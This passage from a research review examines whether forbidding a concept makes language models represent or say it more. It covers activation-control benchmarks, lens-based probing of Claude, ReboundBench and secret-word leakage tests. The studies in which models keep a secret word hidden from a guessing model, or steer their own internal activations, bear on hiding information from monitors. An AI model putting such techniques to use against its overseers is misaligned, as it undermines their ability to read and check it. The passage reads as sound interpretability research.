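These scores are a poor measure of suppression. Almost every model gets a p close to 0.5 on Suppress and on Layer Targeting, so the differences between models come mostly from the other four measures, which all test raising a concept. A model with full marks on those four and zero on the other two would score 0.59, only slightly more than Llama did. Gemma 4 31B, by far the best at suppression, came 21st out of 25. The Suppress score alone is a better measure of whether a model can suppress a concept.

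The low scores of some recent models also need careful interpretation. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the team's blog post about the benchmark, reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families and suggests that newer models may "think" in a form the benchmark doesn't detect. This would be worrying for anyone who relies on concept vectors, but there is no direct evidence for it. Another possibility is that newer models keep the copying task and the extra instruction better separated, so that less of the concept reaches the tokens they are copying. The results for Gemma 4 31B are consistent with this explanation, since it copied acceptably in every trial and barely raised the concept's activation. However, Qwen 3.5 9B copied acceptably in 99.9% of trials and still had one of the highest Engage scores, which the explanation wouldn't predict.

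### Strength, timing and layers

Models have much finer control over raising a concept's activation than over suppressing it. When Kowalski and colleagues asked for a concept at different intensities on a scale of 1 to 4, most models produced levels in roughly the right order. Words worked less reliably than numbers. "Think intensely about" raised the activation further in some models but had the opposite effect in others, such as Mistral Small 3.1 24B. One commenter on the blog post objected that the models may only be representing the task, including the requested intensity.

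Most models could also raise a concept's activation in a particular part of the sentence. The researchers told them to think about the concept only at the beginning, only once in the middle and then stop, or only at the end. The instruction to think about it at the end worked best, and in Gemma 3 27B the concept's projection rose steeply through the final third of the sentence. But their control was coarse. When told to start after the fourth word or to stop halfway, some models did so too early and others too late. Models also failed to confine a concept to punctuation or adjectives.

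Without instructions about where to represent a concept, models represented it mostly on punctuation and on words like "the". When they were told not to think of the concept, any remaining activation was strongest in the same places. Kowalski and colleagues think this is because the activation at a noun or verb in the copied sentence has to encode the right word, which leaves less spare capacity than at a comma. The Gemma replication found the same concentration on small words, but its proposed explanation is that the concept could plausibly come next at these points, as "blood" could after "They watched the". Both explanations account for "the", but the first accounts better for punctuation.

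When told to think about a concept only at a particular layer, such as layer 40 of 62, no model could concentrate it there more than at other layers. This is not very surprising, because hardly any text would teach a model what happens at its own 40th layer, whereas many ordinary writing requests resemble a request to think about something at the end of a sentence. Also, anything an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there for later layers unless something removes it.

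### Training and harder tasks

None of the models were trained to control their activations, as far as the researchers know. To see when the ability develops, they tested two sizes of Olmo, a family of models whose developer publishes snapshots from different stages of training. Early in pre-training, the stage in which a model only learns to predict text, S was between about 0.09 and 0.23. By the end of pre-training it was about 0.38. After the training that turns a model into an assistant, it was 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one.

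Most of the ability therefore appears before assistant training. But these are single estimates without confidence intervals, and the finished Olmo models scored 0.14 and −0.01 on Suppress. Training instead increased the ability to activate a concept on request, probably because the model learned to follow instructions in general.

The third prediction was that a demanding second task would make a prohibited concept more active. Kowalski and colleagues ran a similar test, but they told the model to think about a concept rather than avoid it. They gave Gemma 3 27B polynomials to differentiate and factorise, at five levels of difficulty, while telling it to think about one of 30 concepts. Without a concept to think about, the model's accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The concept stayed active at every level except the hardest, where the result was too uncertain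 to tell. Thinking about the concept did not make the answers worse.

The average rise in the other 29 concepts was subtracted to check that the effect was specific to the requested one. The difference shrank by about 0.026 d′ per level of difficulty, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.011, so there may have been no decline. The activations of unrequested concepts did rise on harder problems, which somewhat resembles distraction in people.

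However, the experiment only tested what happens when a model under load is asked to think of something. It had no "don't think" condition, so the prediction remains untested in this setting, although adding that instruction to the same problems would be easy.

### Prohibited concepts and mentioned concepts

Most of the copying experiments don't include a condition that names the concept without prohibiting it, so they can't show whether a prohibition raises activation more than simply using the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, set out to test a similar question. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a task, such as describing an arctic environment, either on its own, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They repeated this for 17 concepts and used probes to estimate how strongly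 each was present.

Probe scores were highest when the instruction was to include the concept, lower when the concept was forbidden, and much lower when it was absent. Two other models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, showed the same order when the prohibition described the concept without naming it. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that prohibited concepts persist inside the model. They did not consistently find the stronger white bear effect, in which a prohibited concept is more active than a mentioned one.

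The first conclusion seems to conflict with the copying experiments, where a prohibited concept had almost returned to its level when not named. Much of the conflict probably comes from where the activations behind the first conclusion were measured. The largest differences between forbidden and absent concepts came from averages that included the prompt's tokens, where the forbidden words themselves appear. Averaged over all tokens, the difference peaked at 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the first layer, where a model has done little more than register which words it is reading. At the last token alone, the difference peaked at 0.28 in layer 3 and then shrank in deeper layers. The instruction was also different, since a model can obey an order not to mention bears however strongly it represents them.

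The second conclusion has the same weakness as the meta-analysis of white bear studies, which compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. We would expect a model to represent a white bear if it has to include one in its description. A fairer comparison would use a prompt that mentions the bear in passing, without any instruction about it, and would measure only the tokens the model writes. Lindsey's control sentence "I often think about aquariums" comes close, but he compared it with its negation, not with the prohibition.

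## Does the wording of the instruction matter?

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares forbidding a concept with merely naming it in the prompt, which most of the copying experiments do not do. In Claude models, a forbidden concept appeared on the Jacobian lens about as often as one that was only named. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant made it appear much less often.

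### Three tasks and five kinds of prompt

Gurnee and colleagues ran the experiment on three sizes of Claude with three tasks. In the category task, the model is told to think about something like citrus fruits while copying a sentence. In the arithmetic task, it copies the sentence while working out a sum such as 3² − 2. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", and at later layers still "seven", the answer. In the line-width task, the model reads a passage and silently counts the characters in each line. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the lens showed "lines" and "length", then "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

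For the first two tasks, a trial counts as positive if the target is the lens's top-ranked word for at least one token position in any layer. The line-width score is the share of top-ranked numbers that match the true width.

Each type of instruction had five to eight phrasings. The table gives an example of each type, with the results for the category and arithmetic tasks.

| Prompt | Example | How often the target ranked first |
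|---|---|---|
| Not named | No instruction | Almost never |
| Irrelevant | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below the merely-named rate in every model |
| Forbidden | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About the merely-named rate |
| Merely named | X appears with no instruction attached | In most trials |
| Requested | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than when merely named |

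The first of the five predictions from ironic process theory therefore holds clearly for these models, since a forbidden concept is far more active than one the prompt doesn't name. The second does not, because the prohibition added little or nothing to the effect of using the word. According to Anthropic's summary, telling Claude to avoid a thought partly brings it to mind, as with the white bear. That is true compared with a prompt that never mentions the concept, but mentioning it in passing has much the same effect, so the prohibition seems to be useless rather than counterproductive.

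However, this scoring rule would probably miss a small increase. If naming a concept already puts it at the top of the lens in most trials, and even a direct request adds only a little, a prohibition has little room to raise the rate. In a separate test with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five somewhere in the copied sentence in nearly every trial, as did the requested concept. Because that score doesn't separate "think" from "don't think", it can't rule out a modest rebound either.

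### Why "irrelevant" might work better

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can lower a concept's presence when the prompt presents the concept as irrelevant to the task, but they don't establish why. The model may have to follow a prohibition for as long as it writes, and so keep a representation of the rule, including the forbidden concept. Anderson and Huddleston made a similar point about people, who have to remember the white bear in order to avoid it. A statement that citrus fruits are irrelevant would give the model nothing to check, so it could copy the sentence as though the statement weren't there.

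Another possible explanation is that a forceful opening like "Whatever you do" draws attention to what follows. The two example phrasings differ in both their forcefulness and what they say about the concept, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Comparing a mild prohibition with an emphatic statement that the concept is irrelevant would help.

Even when the prompt called the concept irrelevant, the concept stayed above its baseline level, measured when the prompt didn't name it. The safest choice for a prompt writer is to leave the concept out. If it has to appear, calling it irrelevant is probably better than forbidding it, at least for Claude and for harmless concepts like these.

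### The line-width task

The line-width results differed from the others in every condition. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the task is harder to do and to describe. The model has to keep a running count of characters. The instructions ranged from a plain request to count them to a vaguer request for the column number. In Opus 4.5, the share of correct numbers varied from 14% to 56% depending on the phrasing, although every phrasing asked for the same thing.

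Another, simpler reason to expect a difference is that mentioning line width can't prime the number 40 in the way that mentioning citrus fruits primes an orange. The mention of citrus fruits already supplies most of what the model needs to represent an orange, but the model can only get the number 40 by counting.

Numbers appeared on the lens when the researchers asked how long the lines were, but not when the model simply continued a text. For one passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. When asked for the number's first letter instead, the model wrote only "F", but numbers appeared at more positions. None of these prompts told the model to think about numbers, so a question alone can bring a concept into the J-space.

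### Giving the model something else to think about

People trying to avoid a thought often look for a distraction. A prompt could offer the model one, and another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests which kind might work. They told the model to concentrate on two things while copying a sentence. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, and one was among the lens's top ten words at a token, the other was too 46% of the time. The rate was 53% in a control that paired separate prompts, each with only one of the instructions, so the two concepts hardly interfered with each other.

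A concept and a sum did interfere with each other, sharing a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The effect was larger for the sum, whose answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when it was the only task.

If the same holds for forbidden concepts, telling a model to think about farm animals would do little to displace the concept of citrus fruits, while giving it a sum to solve might remove that concept from some tokens. In people, mental load is supposed to have the opposite effect. But this experiment didn't test a prohibition under load, because both instructions asked the model to think of something.

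### Why the studies seem to disagree

In most open models, a forbidden concept returned to about its baseline level, but in Claude it ranked first on the lens in most trials. The table shows how the three main studies differ.

| Study | Baseline | Score | Models | Forbidden concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Unrelated words | Cosine similarity with a concept vector | Nine Claude models, up to Opus 4.1 | Above baseline in most models |
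| Kowalski and colleagues | Same prompt without the instruction | Projection on a concept vector, averaged over the copied tokens | 25 open models | Close to baseline in most models |
| Gurnee and colleagues | No instruction, and prompts that merely name the concept | Whether the target ranks first on the J-lens at any layer and token | Three later Claude models | Far above the first baseline, level with the second |

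Part of the conflict comes from the word "baseline". One study found that prohibiting a concept returns its score to the level seen when the prompt doesn't mention it, and another found that the score stays at the level seen when the prompt merely names it. Both would be true of a model in which naming a concept hardly raises its score. Kowalski and colleagues didn't test a prompt that merely named the concept, so this might be true of their open models.

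This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used a not-named baseline and still got different results. The way they scored the activations probably accounts for much of the rest. Suppose a copied sentence has 12 tokens, and a forbidden concept's projection rises by 6 units at one of them and doesn't change at the others. The average rises by 6 / 12 = 0.5. If the baseline average typically varies by 2 units between sentences, d′ is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, which looks like almost no effect. But if 6 units are enough to put the word at the top of the lens, the trial counts as positive under the any-position rule, just as it would if the projection had risen by 6 units at every token.

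The replication on Gemma 3 27B found a similar pattern, with the forbidden concept appearing only at isolated tokens. The any-position rule is lenient, but it almost never detected the target when the prompt didn't name it, so its detections aren't just noise.

The two scores also use different directions. Only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance lies in the J-space, so the cosine between the full vector and its J-space part is about √0.065, or 0.25. If a prohibition leaves a trace of the concept only along that part, the trace's projection onto the full vector is about a quarter of its size.

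How well a model appears to suppress a concept can depend heavily on the score used. Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model, had the second-best Suppress score in the benchmark. But when Kowalski and colleagues applied the J-lens to 13 of their models, Qwen was one of only two in which the forbidden concept appeared in at least 10% of trials, making it one of the worst suppressors by that measure.

The same test suggests that the models also differ. In the other 11 models, the forbidden concept appeared on the lens in fewer than 10% of trials, even though it only had to be among the top ten words. The rule was stricter in one respect, because it used one layer per concept instead of all of them, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. In nine of the 13 models, the lens detected requested concepts in 76–99% of trials, so it could usually detect a concept that was strongly present. It detected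 them less reliably in the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B, so a low rate for forbidden concepts in those models is weaker evidence that the concepts were absent.

Some of the gap may come from the prompts. Kowalski and colleagues used one prohibition, "Do not think about X while you write", and ten concrete nouns, whereas the Claude experiments used several phrasings and categories, as well as sums. If wording changes the result as much as it seems to in Claude, a benchmark with one phrasing can't measure how well a model suppresses concepts in general.

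A shared test would need all five kinds of prompt from the first table, with the same concepts and sentences for each. It would also need several phrasings of each instruction, chosen in advance, and a neutral instruction of similar length as a control. Most importantly, the results should include both the average projection and the best lens rank for every trial. The concepts should have single-token names, because the lens works poorly on multi-token names.

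Much of this would be easy to do on open models. The lens code and the benchmark's code and data are public, so researchers would mainly need to add new prompts. Anthropic would have to run the comparison with Claude, because outsiders can't read the activations of its models.

### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

All these results concern a concept unrelated to the text being copied. An instruction that contradicts the text has a more limited effect on the model's activations.

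Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a function written in JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, another programming language. In other tests, they told it to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, and that a lowercase word was in capitals. They used 24 examples for each of the four properties and paired every example with a text that really had the imagined property, such as actual Python code.

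They took two measurements at the text's tokens. The first was how strongly the name of the imagined property, such as "python", appeared on the J-lens. The second used a probe for the property itself, which they made by subtracting the average activation for texts without the property from the average for texts with it. They then removed the probe's J-space component, using 25 J-lens vectors, so that it measured only what lay outside the J-space.

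The instruction typically raised the property's name on the lens by several standard deviations, but the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline for all four properties. Real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, so it could detect the property when present. The model had "python" in its J-space while the rest of its activations still represented the code as something other than Python.

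Removing the J-space component makes the result slightly less surprising, because the probe could not have picked up any change there. But the J-space is only a small part of an activation. The instruction could have changed the rest, and it mostly didn't. That stability is probably useful, because a model that lost track of which language it was reading would make mistakes with the code.

Conversely, a sentence that really was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. In another experiment, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. It used the tense in both cases, but the question determined whether "past" entered the J-space. When the model had to predict the next word, it chose one that fitted the tense, but "past" did not appear on the lens. When it had to say when the events took place, "past"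 appeared while it was still reading.

An instruction can therefore change which concepts appear on the lens without changing how the model represents the text, so a prohibition might remove a word from the lens while the model still represents the property elsewhere. The imagination experiment doesn't test this directly, because the model had to add a property rather than ignore one. For a direct test, researchers could show the model real Python code, tell it either that the language is irrelevant or not to think about Python, and check whether the probe's score falls as the word becomes less prominent on the lens.

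## Does telling a model not to mention a word make it say it more?

In most tests, telling a model not to mention a word makes it use the word less often than if the prompt had never brought it up. The exceptions are mainly older, weaker models and prompts where the model was unlikely to use the word anyway. Bans work less well against ideas associated with the word, which can shape a text even when the word never appears.

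Developers rely on such bans. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training that rewarded creature metaphors in an optional "Nerdy" personality. The habit then spread to other conversations. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a ban on such words to the instructions for its coding tool, Codex. The ban also covered gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how well the ban worked, but several research groups have tested similar ones.

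### How often bans fail

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They used conversations designed to lead towards a topic, for example from one sports brand to its competitor, and measured how often a chatbot brought the topic up with and without an instruction to avoid it.

| Model | Without the ban | With the ban |
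|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The ban slightly raised the smallest model's rate of mentioning the forbidden topic but cut GPT-4's by more than half. The researchers then trained the two OpenHermes models to avoid whatever topic a prompt forbids, and their rates with the ban fell to 17% and 15%. Naming a topic therefore doesn't force even a small model to mention it. The original versions probably hadn't learned to follow this kind of instruction.

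More recent small models are better at avoiding banned words. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using several related ones. Only 34.0% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules when the prompt left out the list of forbidden words, compared with 91.2% when the prompt listed and banned them. GPT-OSS 20B's rate rose from 24.7% to 72.2%, and reached 97.4% when the model could reason before answering. Blocking the forbidden words during generation raised Gemma's rate to 98.5%, so a developer who can do this doesn't have to rely on the prompt.

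Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked at when bans fail, using an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to answer 2,500 questions in one word, and the ban applied to the obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. If P₀ is the probability of that answer without the ban, the chance of the model using it anyway was roughly:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

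This gives 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it would certainly have used. The test is hard because the model has to find another single word when the best one is forbidden.

The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in about 16% of the questions. This mattered most for words that started with a probability below 0.2. In 942 of the 1,004 questions with such words, the model's top answer obeyed the ban, and the word's probability fell by only 0.02 on average because it was already low. In the other 62, it rose by 0.41. The net effect was a slight increase, so forbidding a word that the model probably wouldn't have used can do more harm than good. But Rana compared the ban with a prompt that didn't contain the word, so the increase might come from mentioning the word rather than from forbidding it.

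Image generators have a similar problem. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) shows that people can exploit it to get pictures that break a generator's policies. The paper's remedies, which borrow from cognitive therapy, reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

### ReboundBench

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that bans backfire. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, they conclude that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. Their dataset, ReboundBench, contains 5,000 prompts. Each gives a topic, forbids a word and continues with distractor text. For example, one prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep", and then mentions cows and pigs.

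The distractor text is up to 1,024 tokens long and comes in three kinds. Semantic distractors are about the topic, syntactic ones are grammatical but have little content, and repetition distractors restate the surrounding text. Mann and colleagues measured how likely the forbidden word was to come right after each prompt in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS 20B.

They express the results in terms of surprisal, which measures in bits how unexpected a word is:

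surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, and one with a probability of 1/256 has a surprisal of 8 bits. If a word's probability rises from 1/1,024 to 1/256, its surprisal therefore falls by 2 bits. The rebound at a given distractor length is the fall in surprisal relative to the longest distractors:

rebound = surprisal after the longest distractors − surprisal after a distractor of this length

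The table shows the rebound in bits, averaged over all distractor lengths, with negative values counted as zero.

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2 350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom 560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT 2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
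| Qwen3 14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Semantic distractors had the largest effect on average, though they ranked first in only five of the nine models. Repetition had the smallest average effect. GPT-OSS 20B showed almost no rebound. Some of the other models, such as GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions, so there was little reason to expect them to follow "do not mention" as an instruction.

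The main problem is the baseline, which uses the same kind of prompt and the same ban but a much longer distractor. Mann and colleagues assume that the ban has mostly worn off by the end of the longer distractor, leaving the word at its natural probability. But the effect of having just read the word would have worn off too. A model is generally more likely to use a word that appeared a moment ago than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, so this measure could show a rebound even if the ban had no effect. The prompts also stop at different points in different sentences, which by itself can change how well a noun fits next.

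The timing fits this simpler explanation. In the eight models with a clear rebound, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says the rebound grows with longer distractors. Mann and colleagues treat longer distractors as a heavier mental load. If they are, the word became less likely as the load increased, which is the opposite of what ironic process theory predicts.

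ReboundBench also has a neutral condition, but it omits the whole instruction, including the word. No condition names the word without forbidding it. Replacing "Do not mention sheep" with something like "Some farms keep sheep", with everything else unchanged, would give the missing baseline. Until someone runs that comparison, ReboundBench can't show that forbidding a word makes a model more likely to say it than just mentioning the word does.

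### Attention heads

A forbidden word in the prompt could affect the output through the model's attention heads. Mann and colleagues switched off the more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. About 27% of the heads raised the probability, 30% lowered it, and the rest made little difference. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. The heads that lowered the probability most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were around layers 12 to 17.

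It is unclear whether these heads respond to the ban or just to the word, without a comparison prompt that mentions the word but doesn't ban it. Language models often have to repeat words from their prompts, and heads that help with this would probably make "sheep" more likely in any text that mentions sheep.

Ramnauth and Scassellati measured attention to the forbidden concept's tokens in a related model, Llama 3.1 8B. On average, these tokens received slightly less attention when the prompt forbade the concept (about 1.0%) than when it asked for the concept (about 1.2%). In some middle-layer heads, they received more attention under the ban. The largest increase was 6.8 percentage points, in head 4 of layer 14.

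That head also stood out when they compared the ban with a ban on something unrelated (p = 0.0057), but the comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. The model has 1,024 heads, so about six should have a p-value that low by chance.

Attention to a word is also a poor guide to whether the model will say it. Rana found that Qwen2.5-7B attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the cases where the ban failed and 93% of the cases where it worked. The two groups differed more in the last six layers, especially in the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. These networks pushed towards the forbidden word in both groups, but more strongly when the ban failed.

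### Do the probes detect the concept or the instruction?

Ramnauth and Scassellati used five versions of each prompt, in which they requested the concept, forbade it, forbade a description of it, forbade something unrelated, or left the concept out. The table gives each version's probe scores at the layer where the versions forbidding the concept and leaving it out differed most.

| Tokens used | Layer | Absent | Forbidden | Requested |
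|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, averaged | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| The last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 |

The first two rows cover the tokens that name the concept, so the probes may just be detecting the name. At layer 0, before any attention head has brought in context, the forbidden and requested concepts both scored 0.802 on their own tokens. By layer 12, the requested concept scored 0.903 and the forbidden one 0.830.

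In the last row, the forbidden concept scored much higher than the requested one, which looks like a true white bear effect. Oddly, though, the requested concept scored no higher than the absent one. The wording of the prompts may explain these scores. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with other words, so the final token comes right after "white bear" in only one of them. A fair comparison would put the concept in the same place in both sentences.

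Some prompts forbade a description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", to rule out the effect of the word itself. Average scores were still 0.55 in Llama, 0.46 in Mistral 7B and 0.54 in Gemma 7B, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 when the concept was absent, so the probes detect more than a particular word. But the description still refers to a polar bear, so the probes could be responding to the instruction here too.

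### Semantic leakage

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, use the term semantic leakage for cases where irrelevant information in a prompt influences what a model writes. They found it in all 13 models they tested, with prompts that didn't forbid any words. *Guilt by Association* (2026) shows that it can happen even when the information is about a different person. When a prompt mentions that Henry likes koalas and then asks for Michael's favourite food, the mention of koalas affects the answer.

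A forbidden word could leak in the same way. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that 48.3% of outputs explicitly mentioned the concept when the prompt asked for it, 10.0% did when the prompt left it out, and none did when the prompt forbade it. However, they excluded outputs that broke the ban, and only 375 of 408 remained in that condition. If all 33 missing outputs mentioned the concept, the true rate was about 8%, not much lower than when the prompt left it out.

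They also measured how similar in meaning the remaining texts were to the forbidden concept. Similarity was 0.012 higher than when the concept was absent. This is a small effect (d = 0.23), about a tenth of the increase when the prompt asked for the concept. They interpret it as leakage. But forbidding something unrelated, such as flowers, raised similarity even more, to 0.299 versus 0.284 for forbidding the concept itself. This makes it doubtful that the ban caused the shift, although the control texts still included some explicit mentions, which would have increased their similarity.

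There is better evidence of leakage in larger models. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, such as "violin", and asked for a short story that did not mention or hint at it. The word never appeared in any story. Another copy of the model read two stories with different secret words and had to choose which story went with a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Holtzman and West also tested a prompt that gave the word without asking the model to hide it, and one that told the model to avoid related themes or images.

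| Model | Word given, no secrecy | Don't reveal it | Avoid related themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 71% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

The first column comes close to a baseline that most studies lack, in which the prompt only names the word. Asking for secrecy reduced leakage in four of the five models and made no difference in Opus, so it backfired in none of them. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that reads "Your word is violin" before a request for a story may reasonably take it as a suggestion to write about violins.

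A score well below 50% also reveals the secret word. When a model tried to avoid everything related to its word, its story seemed less related to the word than the other story did. Opus, for example, wrote about a man hurling plates and speeding down a highway when its secret was "patience". Someone who knew about this habit could reverse the guesses. But avoiding related themes made the word much harder to guess when guessers had to name it themselves instead of choosing between stories. Given up to 20 attempts, they found it in only two of 210 trials, down from 45 with the weaker instruction.

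Leakage also depended on the size of the model and on what it was writing. Holtzman and West detected no leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. This may be why the shift in the smaller Llama model above was so slight. Short jokes didn't leak the secret, largely because models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever it was.

Giving the model a second word to focus on, as a decoy, helped with every model except Sonnet. In Llama 4, the score for the secret word fell to 51%, while the decoy scored 71%. In people, by contrast, a substitute thought did not reliably reduce how often the unwanted thought intruded while they were trying to suppress it.

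Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, saw a similar pattern in ordinary use. They deployed a chatbot called Lita with nine colleagues for a month and forbade it to use certain poetic expressions. These were 9 to 15 times rarer in its messages than in its private notes, where the ban didn't apply. Words for sounds and other sensations, which the ban didn't list, were still more than twice as common in Lita's messages as in the colleagues' own. One participant complained that Lita had a fixation on sound. The ban didn't get rid of the style, but the researchers had no version of Lita without the ban, so they can't tell whether it encouraged the unlisted words.

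### Positive plans in place of prohibitions

An instruction can also tell the model what to do instead. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. In their task, the model sees a question and its answer and writes the reasoning that connects them. Developers use such texts to train other models, but a model that already knows the answer tends to justify it instead of working it out.

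One remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction and a stronger version that threatened the model. They also tried telling the model what to do instead. The model first outlined its reasoning steps without giving any results, writing "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", for example, and then followed the outline.

They measured the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways. Word overlap is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. Step-by-step dependence is how much more easily a model predicts each next word when it can see the answer. Recoverability is how much the finished reasoning helps predict the answer. Lower scores are better on all three.

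| Instruction | Word overlap | Step-by-step dependence | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger prohibition | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Positive plan | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The prohibition slightly reduced word overlap but increased step-by-step dependence. The answer was in the prompt in every condition, so this is one of the few results in which a prohibition did worse than a proper baseline that merely named the answer. Peng and colleagues explain the result with ironic process theory, arguing that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. But they didn't examine the model's activations. Their instruction also asked the model to delay the answer rather than leave it out, and having to build up to an answer is a good reason to keep track of it.

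The positive plan lowered all three scores and produced better training data. Qwen3-8B scored 39.4 on a test of long conversations after training on reasoning written with the plan, compared with 38.2 with no restriction and 35.5 with the prohibition. But the plan adds an extra stage of work, so its advantage may come from planning rather than from the lack of a prohibition. Testing the plan combined with a prohibition would help separate these explanations.

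Rewording an instruction in positive terms also helps in some cases, but the negative word isn't always the problem. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of asking models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for answers of an exact length. Across nine of the models, "Answer using exactly N words" worked 54.9% of the time, and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" worked only 33.8% of the time. But a positive sentence that put the number at the end did almost as badly, at 36.7%. In a larger group of 11 models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain request, despite its two negatives.

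Rana suggests banning a category, such as cities, instead of naming the forbidden word, such as Paris, but did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Ramnauth and Scassellati, who found that texts were about as similar to the forbidden concept when the ban described it (0.282) as when the ban named it (0.284).

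## Why does a forbidden concept stay active?

A forbidden concept could stay active in a model for several reasons. The model may simply have read the word. It may keep a record of the instruction, such as "avoid bread", which involves bread but isn't the same as thinking about bread. Or it may use the concept to check what it is about to write. The best evidence is an experiment in which removing a concept from Claude's activations made Claude worse at avoiding it. This supports the checking explanation, at least when the model has to avoid saying something, but the other explanations may fit the copying experiments better.

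### What each explanation predicts

A forbidden concept may stay active partly because the model has read the word for it. Gurnee and colleagues found that a forbidden concept was roughly as active in Claude as one the prompt merely named, which is what we would expect if only reading the word mattered. But calling the concept irrelevant made it much less active, even though the prompt still contained the word, so reading the word can't be the whole explanation.

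Rana's one-word test gives another reason for doubt. If Qwen2.5-7B answered "Paris" because the ban contained "Paris", the ban should have made the word more likely in most of the cases where it failed. It did so in only 27% of the 624 failures, compared with 13% of the successes. In 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough, and in the rest it made little difference. Naming the word may cause some failures, but more often the ban is too weak.

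The task itself can also activate a concept, even without the ban. Rana used the logit lens to track forbidden answers that the model would very probably have given otherwise. Even when the ban worked, the answer's probability rose until about layer 25 of 28, then fell to an average of 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the ban. The model seems to arrive at the obvious answer and then suppress it in the last few layers.

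If the model keeps a record of the instruction, the concept should stay active for as long as the instruction applies, even when the model writes about something unrelated. The record might also differ from an ordinary representation of bread, in which case a concept vector for bread would detect only part of it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model checks its output, which would mean comparing each possible next word with the forbidden concept. If so, removing the concept should make the model break the rule more often. Removing it should not have this effect if it is only left over from reading the prompt or is a record that the model never uses. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, and they propose changing the activations to test whether the concept helps the model follow the rule.

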